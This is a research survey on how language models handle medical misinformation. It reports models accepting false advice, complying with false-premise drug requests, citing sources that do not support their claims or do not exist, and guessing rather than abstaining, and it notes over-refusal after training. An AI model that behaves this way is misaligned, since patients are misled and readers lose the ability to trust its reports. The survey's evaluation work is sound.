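Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether models would accept false medical advice in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The experiment used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to *Large language models and misinformation*, a *Lancet* text reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where the researchers work, says the false advice came in three settings: real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

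Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false advice about 32% of the time overall, but almost 47% of the time when it appeared in a hospital note and 9% when it came from Reddit. The worst models accepted up to 63.6% of false claims. GPT-4o accepted the fewest, and models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general-purpose ones. One possible explanation is that the medical models were smaller, since larger models tended to accept fewer false claims.

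These results fit Schuster and colleagues' finding that models favor institutional sources over individuals, but they do not isolate the effect of the source. The hospital notes contained newly fabricated recommendations, whereas the Reddit posts repeated common myths that many websites debunk. Models may have rejected the myths because they had already learned that they were false. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same false advice in both a hospital note and a Reddit post.

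To compare wordings more directly, the team presented each item once neutrally and ten times with a named logical fallacy, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the false advice, perhaps because a visibly bad argument draws attention to the claim. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports two exceptions that increased acceptance. One was the appeal to authority, as when the user claims to be a senior clinician who endorses the recommendation. The other was the slippery slope, an argument that one small step will lead to disaster. Patients often report what a doctor supposedly told them, so appeals to authority are likely in ordinary use. The study did not measure whether anyone would have followed the advice.

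### Requests based on a false premise

A user can also introduce a falsehood without asserting it, by asking for something that makes sense only if the falsehood is true. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, unaware that they are the same drug. The researchers tested five models with requests of this kind about 50 drugs. In earlier work, the same models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so lack of knowledge cannot explain their errors on these requests.

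GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, producing false information each time. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 complied with 47. The 70-billion-parameter version did best but still rejected fewer than half. These compliance rates are much higher than the rates in the study by Omar and colleagues, where the models had to judge a piece of advice. Here the models were told to write an explanation without being asked whether its premise was true, and post-training rewards models for doing what the user asks.

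Changing the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers told the models they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When the prompt also told the models to recall the facts about the drug first, both rejected 47 and correctly explained that the two names referred to the same drug. Chen and colleagues caution that reminders tailored to one kind of mistake would be impractical for the wide range of false premises users might have.

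Training worked on a wider range of requests. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of illogical drug requests with appropriate refusals, then tested it on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not among the examples. Rejections rose from 12% to 100%, and 79% gave the correct reason. The improvement extended to false premises about writers, singers and places. But training also led to some unnecessary refusals. The trained GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a similarly trained Llama 3 model with 12 of 20. The researchers consider this balance acceptable, partly because the models explained their refusals, but a patient with an urgent and reasonable question might disagree.

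All five models in that study are now old. The newest models tested in these experiments include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5, and no experiment covers OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. Newer models may well reject more false premises, since GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when it read false claims, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. We have less reason to expect them to be better at telling reliable websites from unreliable ones, because source discernment fell slightly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

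## Tests of answers based on retrieved documents and citations

In the experiments on conflicting sources, researchers supplied the documents. A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation has to find documents and select passages from them. It then writes an answer and attaches citations, which the reader may or may not check. Even a model that handles documents well can give a wrong answer if the system finds the wrong documents or selects the wrong passages.

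### Where an answer can go wrong

A system can retrieve only the documents in its collection. In 2023 the GOLD guideline on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, replaced its "ABCD" scheme for grouping patients with "ABE". A system whose collection ended in 2022 would still use the old scheme, and could cite a genuine guideline for it. A system that holds several versions of the guideline does not necessarily make this error. *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System* describes a system built on Google's NotebookLM that identified the change and used recent versions when asked for a treatment, though the paper illustrates this with a single patient.

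Search software usually fetches the passages that most resemble the question, and these may not contain the evidence needed to answer it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model included them in its answer. In a more serious case, a model treated parvovirus infection as the likely cause of a child's illness and based its search on that. The search did not return the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. A search could also miss a decisive drug trial if the question and the trial report described the condition differently.

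The model must then choose among the passages. A search on methotrexate for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis might return a protocol with daily doses meant for cancer patients. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited gave people that dose to measure how the body processes the drug, and did not examine which doses were safe.

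A model can also drop a caveat. An answer that repeated the 4,000 mg limit from the Canadian acetaminophen leaflet but left out the leaflet's warning about liver disease and alcohol would match its source and could still harm someone the warning applies to.

A citation may lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic devices, which send current both ways and use less energy.

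Finally, readers may not check the sources. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study of physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, some doctors judged answers partly by gut feeling, and checking the references gave them a sense of security. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that patients may lack the time, language skills, database access or medical knowledge to establish that a source exists, supports the specific claim and suits their own situation.

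### How modest error rates compound

Suppose each of the five stages before the reader works 95% of the time. If failures at different stages are independent, the chance that all five work is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

About 23 of every 100 answers would then contain at least one failure. If readers caught half of these, 11 or 12 would still go unnoticed. If each stage instead worked 90% of the time, about 41 of every 100 answers would contain at least one failure.

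Independence means that a failure at one stage makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. This is probably unrealistic, because a question about a rare disease, for example, is hard both to search for and to answer. Of 100 answers, 95 would be free of failures if all the failures fell on the same questions, but only 75 would be if no two failures did. The calculation also exaggerates the harm from each failure, since a model may know the right answer even when the search finds nothing useful.

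Researchers can avoid assuming independence by following the same facts through every stage, as Kim and colleagues did.

### An expert evaluation of medical retrieval

Kim and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used expert answers to derive 1,924 "must-have" statements, each a fact that an adequate answer needs. GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered every question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. Nine medical students judged the passages and citations, and nine residents or clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. Together they made 80,482 judgements.

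The search covered PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and gave the model 16 passages per question. Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the must-have facts, and for 31% of the questions, no passage did. On average, the 16 passages together covered 40.7% of the must-have facts for a question. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6%, and those Llama cited covered 22.1%.

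GPT-4o and Llama both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. They also cited sources that the search had not supplied, which made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers checked a subset of these sources by hand and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62%, or by 12 answers out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. These differences are small, and the annotators agreed only moderately about which statements were factual.

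The results for individual facts suggest that this happened because Llama left out things it knew when the retrieved passages did not mention them. Its completeness score for must-have facts rose from 51.9% without retrieval to 57.1% with it when the search found the fact and Llama cited the passage, but fell from 46.7% to 39.4% when the search missed the fact.

### Why retrieval helps some models more than others

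Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the two weakest stages. Each model first drafted an answer, and the system searched with the draft instead of the original question. A filter trained on the experts' judgements removed passages it classified as irrelevant. The researchers tested this version on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and on 1,278 published clinical cases from the journal *JAMA*. The table shows how retrieval changed each model's accuracy, in percentage points.

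| Model | Benchmarks, ordinary retrieval | Benchmarks, improved retrieval | *JAMA* cases, ordinary retrieval | *JAMA* cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Llama, the weakest model, gained the most from retrieval, while GPT-5.4, the strongest, did better without it. This is probably because GPT-5.4 had already learned most of what these questions test, so the passages did little but distract it, and Llama had more to learn from them. On 2,019 real dermatology records, even ordinary retrieval added 8.2 percentage points to the share of cases in which Llama's first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis, and improved retrieval added 10.5.

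These tests may underestimate what retrieval can do for a strong model. They rarely require information that no model could have learned in training, such as a guideline issued last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records. The tests also used only one search per question. Many current assistants search repeatedly and decide when to stop, which might find more of the missing evidence.

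The citations were still unreliable when accuracy improved. Even with improved retrieval, experts judged 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited in a sample of the *JAMA* cases irrelevant. The model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 dermatology cases that clinicians reviewed, both with and without retrieval.

### Whether cited pages support the answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested whether cited pages supported what the model had written, whereas Kim and colleagues judged whether cited passages contained necessary information. Wu, Wu and colleagues' system, SourceCheckup, generates medical questions from reference texts, collects a model's answer and sources, and splits the answer into individual statements. GPT-4 checks each statement against the sources. A statement passes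 if at least one source in the answer supports it, which is a lenient standard because a reader might have to open every link to find the right one.

Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements to test the automatic checker. According to Stanford HAI's description of an earlier version of the study, GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This makes the checker a reasonable substitute for a single physician, though physicians sometimes disagreed about what counts as support.

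The published study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

The two GPT-4o figures also show why it is a poor assumption that each statement's support is independent of the others'. If an answer had five statements, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of answers would be fully supported. The actual share was just over half, so unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers. The type of question may explain some of this clustering. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4 with web search fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions based on a Reddit forum where the public asks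 doctors for advice. It did better on questions based on Mayo Clinic pages and on UpToDate, a reference work for physicians.

Checking a statement against its source doesn't establish whether it is true, because the source may be wrong and an unsupported statement may still be correct. But some of the errors involved more than missing evidence. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, while its source had concluded that the evidence did not support giving each criterion equal weight.

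### Newer models and exact quotations

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models against a stricter standard. Its 14 models had to answer 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes and attach an exact quotation from a clinical guideline to every claim. Every model received the same sections of four guidelines, so differences between the models' results came from writing and quoting. A language model judged whether each quotation alone supported every detail of its claim. On a sample of 70 claims, this judge agreed with two human annotators from the research team about as well as they agreed with each other.

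The table shows how the claims of six models fared in these checks. Each figure is a share of all the model's claims. The last column also counts claims for which the judge later found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports claim | Including evidence found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
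| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The larger models almost always copied a real passage correctly, but their claims often went beyond what the passage supported. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks. Most claims that lacked full support had additions like this. In 40 of Opus 5's 645 claims with a quotation, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did, and in nine it extended advice to a wider group of patients. Quotations very rarely contradicted the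 claim in any model's answers.

Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences contain more details to support. But Opus 5 also scored lower than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length, so length explains only part of the difference.

The last column is closer to SourceCheckup's standard because it counts support anywhere in the text the model read. By that measure, about 7% of GPT-5.4's claims were unsupported, compared with about 30% for GPT-4o with web search. Models have probably improved, but the newer test was also easier. Another model wrote the test's questions from the same four guidelines, so the collection always contained the answers, whereas a web search may find nothing suitable.

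*Med-V1* (2026) reported a less favourable result when it compared models with human experts on 40 biomedical questions. The researchers matched each citation to an article in PubMed and checked whether the article supported the claim. GPT-5 averaged 18.6 to 36.3 claims per answer across seven citation instructions, but only 2.6 to 8.3 of them were supported. The human answers averaged 10.3 supported claims. GPT-5 made more supported claims than GPT-4o, but readers had to find them among many more unsupported ones.

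### Whether the model used the page it cites

A working link shows only that a page exists. Even if the page supports the claim, the model may have produced the claim from stored knowledge and then looked for a matching page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited page supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it.

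To verify today's answer, a reader only needs the cited page to support it. Faithfulness, meaning that the model based its answer on that page, matters more when the page changes. Suppose a hospital lowers the dose limit in its protocol from 4,000 mg to 3,000 mg. A model that bases its answer on the protocol will give the new limit, while one that answers from memory may keep giving the old limit and cite the new protocol for it.

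Nobody can tell the two kinds of citation apart by reading the answer, so Wallat and colleagues designed a test. They took a few words from a model's answer, added them to a passage that did not support it, and asked the question again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model was probably matching words. They tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. When the altered passage was one the model had considered relevant but not cited, 57% of citations moved.

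*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with smaller models and added a comparison without the planted words. In one case, Qwen2.5 correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the correct article was still available.

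The citation moved in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a fourth based on web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the two studies used different models, planted words and scoring. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case.

In another version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage every time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the high rate with them is not evidence of widespread word-matching.

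Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two followed the planted words about as often as the original model did, and the third slightly more often. The experiment could have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points. It also detects only one kind of unfaithful citation. A model that answers from memory and then cites the best-matching page would pass, so some of the citations that stayed in place may also have been unfaithful.

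van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped activations between the two runs to see which ones changed the decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and much less on the activations at the point where the model produced its answer. In a medical system, this could mean that a page gets a citation because it names the right drug, whatever it reports about the dose. The evidence comes from one small model and simple factual questions.

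### Possible remedies

Developers can restrict retrieval to selected medical literature. Comparisons of specialised products with general-purpose models have reached opposite conclusions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians preferred the specialised tool OpenEvidence on accuracy, source quality and three other measures, by margins of 25 to 39 percentage points. The main test used 620 questions that doctors asked on OpenEvidence's own platform, but the result was similar on 187 questions from an outside benchmark.

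*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI with three general-purpose models and found the opposite. The best general model scored 97.4% on licensing exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. JMIR reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in their methods, and demanded a retraction. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the collection, because the products also use different models and instructions.

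Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the collection more directly by giving the same models different sources. On the *JAMA* cases, medical reference works alone reduced accuracy, as did Wikipedia alone. Only the combined collection helped with every type of question. A narrow collection may exclude bad pages but also lack a fact that a case requires. It may also suit some countries better than others. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries rated about 88% of OpenEvidence's answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. However, answers to searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than answers to searches from elsewhere.

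Grading evidence could help a system choose among the pages it finds, for example by ranking a current guideline above a superseded one or a large trial above a single case report. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends assessing each source's date, study design, patient group and institutional authority, but does not test this approach. The filter in Kim and colleagues' study graded only relevance. Together, the filter and the new search method raised the share of cited passages that were relevant from 49.0% to 63.7% in 27 *JAMA* cases. Models hardly adjust for a website's reliability on their own, so developers would probably have to supply quality grades too.

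Stronger evidence supports using software to check the finished answer. In Zhang and colleagues' test, searching again for missing evidence raised the fully supported share of Claude Opus 5's claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The remaining 14.9% would need correction or removal. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes a system that checks and corrects each fact in an answer separately. Neither approach would catch a claim based on an outdated guideline, because the claim would match its source.

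The system can also refuse to answer when it finds too little evidence. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The models did so on 15% to 52% of questions, depending on the model, although they all came from the same original model and read the same passages. A written instruction therefore does not set a consistent standard for how much evidence is enough.

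Refusing to answer can also withhold useful information. If the system in Kim and colleagues' study had declined whenever the search found nothing relevant, it would have refused 31% of the questions. Yet GPT-4o scored 56.4% for completeness on the must-have facts that the search had missed. A system could instead answer from stored knowledge, with a clear note that it found no source, so that a patient asking about a dose would know to check with a pharmacist.

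## Benchmarks of factual knowledge and willingness to abstain

When a search finds nothing useful, an assistant has only its stored knowledge, and the user is safer if the assistant abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Factual benchmarks test both knowledge and willingness to abstain with large sets of short questions, often with search turned off.

### How a factual benchmark works

Benchmark writers look for questions with one short answer that a grader can check. They could ask in what year the maker of Extra-Strength Tylenol announced a lower daily maximum of 3,000 mg, because the only correct answer is 2011, but not how much acetaminophen is safe, because reputable sources give different limits. The grader, usually another language model, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, wrong or not attempted. For the Tylenol question, "2009", the year of the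 FDA working group's advice, would be marked wrong, and "I don't know" would be marked not attempted.

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, was an early and influential test of this kind. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, for example by asking what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if models that fit the training text more closely also repeat more of its popular errors. "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score without answering anything, and the researchers scored informativeness separately.

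A high score on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence that a model is truthful. The questions and answers have been public for five years, so a model may have learned them in training, and Bang and colleagues found that some of the reference answers were wrong. The benchmark also mainly tests whether a model repeats falsehoods it has learned, and shows much less about what the model does when it has never seen the relevant fact.

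Later benchmarks test knowledge of obscure facts instead. In 2025, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from an older OpenAI benchmark. They removed duplicates and corrected or dropped unreliable reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score when the benchmark was released, 55.6%, and Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, averages scores from four tests: stored knowledge, search, questions about images, and answers based on a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro also led that suite, with 68.8%.

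Neither result shows how Gemini 3 Pro behaved when it lacked an answer. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a preview version of the model answered 54% of questions correctly but gave a wrong answer to 88% of the rest, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law, and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each question once, without tools.

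The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

"Guessing rate" is a clearer name, because the figure is the share of a model's non-correct responses in which it gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining. Those wrong answers include learned falsehoods as well as hallucinations.

The latest rates differ widely between developers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

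Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the first guesses at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and the second at Argon's. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 500 questions, or 295, and the second to 4%, or 20. In the table, neither model gives partial answers.

| | Guessing rate 59% | Guessing rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong | 295 | 20 |
| Not attempted | 205 | 480 |
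| Share of given answers that are right | 63% | 96% |

A benchmark that reported only accuracy would rank these models equally, but they are very different for readers. More than a third of the answers from the model that guesses often are wrong, and they may look no different from the correct ones.

However, a low guessing rate does not indicate knowledge, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. On an older version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

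### How the penalty for errors changes the ranking

Any single score has to put a price on wrong answers. SimpleQA Verified uses a measure called F1, which is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those attempted. This simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (attempted + all questions)

The frequent guesser in the example would get an F1 of 56% and the cautious model 66%, so F1 penalises guessing only mildly. One more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1, or 28% for a model at 56%.

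AA-Omniscience's stricter net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which gives the two example models 20.5 and 48. This corresponds to a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 50%, in Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule. The table applies four penalties to real models, using shares of correct and wrong answers calculated from Artificial Analysis's published figures. Those figures are rounded, so the last column is approximate.

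| Model and effort | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than the other models and scores highest when the penalty for errors is small, even though its calculated guessing rate is about 57%. With a penalty of 3, it scores about the same as both Gemini models. With a penalty of 9, Argon scores highest despite giving the fewest correct answers. With the penalty of 99 used in the methotrexate example, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

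The Claude models' scores at high penalties may be too low. Kalai and colleagues recommend telling a model the penalty in advance, and a model told that it would lose 9 points for an error might abstain more often. Artificial Analysis tested the models under one standard set of conditions, so its figures measure how much a model guesses under those conditions, not how well it could abstain if told to.

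Scoring models on their guessing rate can lower a model's score when it learns a correct answer. In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-guesses (100% minus the guessing rate) a weight of 5%. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 9 without a full answer, so these two components contribute 10.04 points. If the model answered one of those nine correctly, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its 12 errors would make up 60% of the 20 questions it didn't get right, up from 57% of 21, and the contribution would fall to 10.00. The drop is tiny, but it is a reason not to read the guessing rate alone.

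### Faulty reference answers, automated graders and leaked questions

Mistakes in the benchmark also distort the guessing rate more as accuracy rises, because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Suppose 2 of every 100 reference answers are wrong. A model that knew every fact would answer all 100 questions and have two answers marked wrong, giving it an accuracy of 98% and a guessing rate of 100%. The distortion would be smaller for a model like Claude Fable 5.2. If two of its 12 wrong answers per 100 questions were really right, its guessing rate would be 53% instead of 57%.

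Faulty reference answers are a realistic concern because Artificial Analysis generated the questions automatically with a language-model agent. This makes a large benchmark affordable, but the agent can misread its source or write a question with two defensible answers.

Graders also make mistakes, and these matter most for cautious models. Argon makes so few errors that if a grader wrongly rejected one in 50 of its correct answers, its apparent guessing rate would rise from 4% to nearly 6%. A grader must also decide whether "4 grams" matches "4,000 mg" and how to score a range. Artificial Analysis puts partial answers in a separate category and does not count them as guesses.

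Scores can change for reasons unrelated to the model. In September 2026, before v1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's guessing rate at 15%. A month later the rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's had barely changed, from 51% to 50%. The firm says v1.1 removed saturated questions, which models now answer too easily for the results to be informative. That alone is unlikely to explain Argon's drop, because removing questions that a model gets right does not change its guessing rate. Whatever the cause, rates from the two versions are not comparable.

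Chance matters less, but it still matters when models get one attempt per question. If two models each fail to answer about 1,000 questions correctly, chance alone could make their guessing rates differ by about four percentage points. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra (59%) and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (55%) is about that size.

Contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data, would make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, so it can check for contamination by comparing scores on the two sets. It found that, across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. If many models had memorised the public questions, they would have scored higher on them. The comparison could still miss one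 contaminated model among the 86, or a leak that affected both sets.

### What the questions leave out

Requiring one checkable answer excludes disputed questions, such as whether taking acetaminophen during pregnancy harms the child. A model that answers from a new guideline could also lose a point if the answer key is out of date.

Benchmarks also leave out badly phrased questions. A real user might type "can i have 2 more of the white ones" without naming the tablets. The best response is to ask what they are, but a factual benchmark would probably mark that as not attempted.

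These scores also don't reflect how much harm an error would do. Artificial Analysis breaks results down by domain, but it scales each domain's scores relative to the other models. A reader can see which model did better on health questions, but not whether its errors there were dangerous.

Testing models without tools may exaggerate how often real products are wrong, since many search the web. But a model that decides when to search must still refrain from guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, suggest that models with less knowledge but a low guessing rate may suit systems with outside tools, because they can use those tools for the questions they cannot answer. In the 1,000-question example, the cautious model would send 480 questions to a search engine, while the other would send 205 and answer 295 wrongly from memory.

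### Whether newer models show more restraint

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues found only three with a net score above zero. After Gemini 3 Pro was added, four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13, mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

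The table shows how OpenAI's and Google's models scored on the original version of the benchmark. The last column is the guessing rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Model | Reported | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | September 2026 | 59% | 92% | 38 |
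| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Late 2025 | 54% | 88% | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered many more questions correctly than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5, but when it lacked the correct answer, it guessed more often instead of abstaining. It still gave fewer wrong answers overall because it lacked the answer to fewer questions. A user who asked only questions the model couldn't answer correctly would have received slightly more wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.

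Models then abruptly became more willing to abstain. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 41 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. At the old guessing rate, GPT-6 Astra would have given about 34 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 19. Google's Argon improved more, but this may have reduced its accuracy. It answered 5% fewer of all the questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, perhaps partly because a model that stops guessing also loses its lucky guesses. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost equal net scores, at 42 and 43.

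These jumps between neighbouring models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, and that they can reduce it without giving up much knowledge. Greater capability does not by itself reduce guessing. On v1.1, at the same maximum effort, the guessing rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, although the newer model scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index. The increase in guessing is probably too large to be chance. The rate can also vary with a single model's effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. When Google moved from Argon to Carbon, correct answers rose from 48 to 58 per 100 questions, while wrong answers rose from about two to about five.

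## Medical advice graded by physicians

A grader needs only the reference answer to mark a factual benchmark question. Medical advice is harder to mark, because a single reply may contain a likely diagnosis, two tests, a drug and a warning about when to go to hospital. It can be right about most of these and still be dangerous. Evaluations of medical advice therefore give a model a written case or a conversation and let it answer in its own words. Physicians list what a good answer should include and avoid, and in some evaluations they also rate how much harm each mistake could do.

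### How true sentences can add up to dangerous advice

Suppose someone with type 1 diabetes writes that they have been vomiting since morning and asks how to settle their stomach. The model answers that small sips of water are easier to keep down than a full glass, that bland food is a sensible first meal, and that most stomach bugs pass within a few days. All three statements are true, and a reader could find a reputable web page to support each one.

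But vomiting in someone with type 1 diabetes can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a life-threatening condition in which a lack of insulin lets acids called ketones build up in the blood. The answer should have included advice to check glucose and ketones at once, keep taking insulin, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the person had no way to check.

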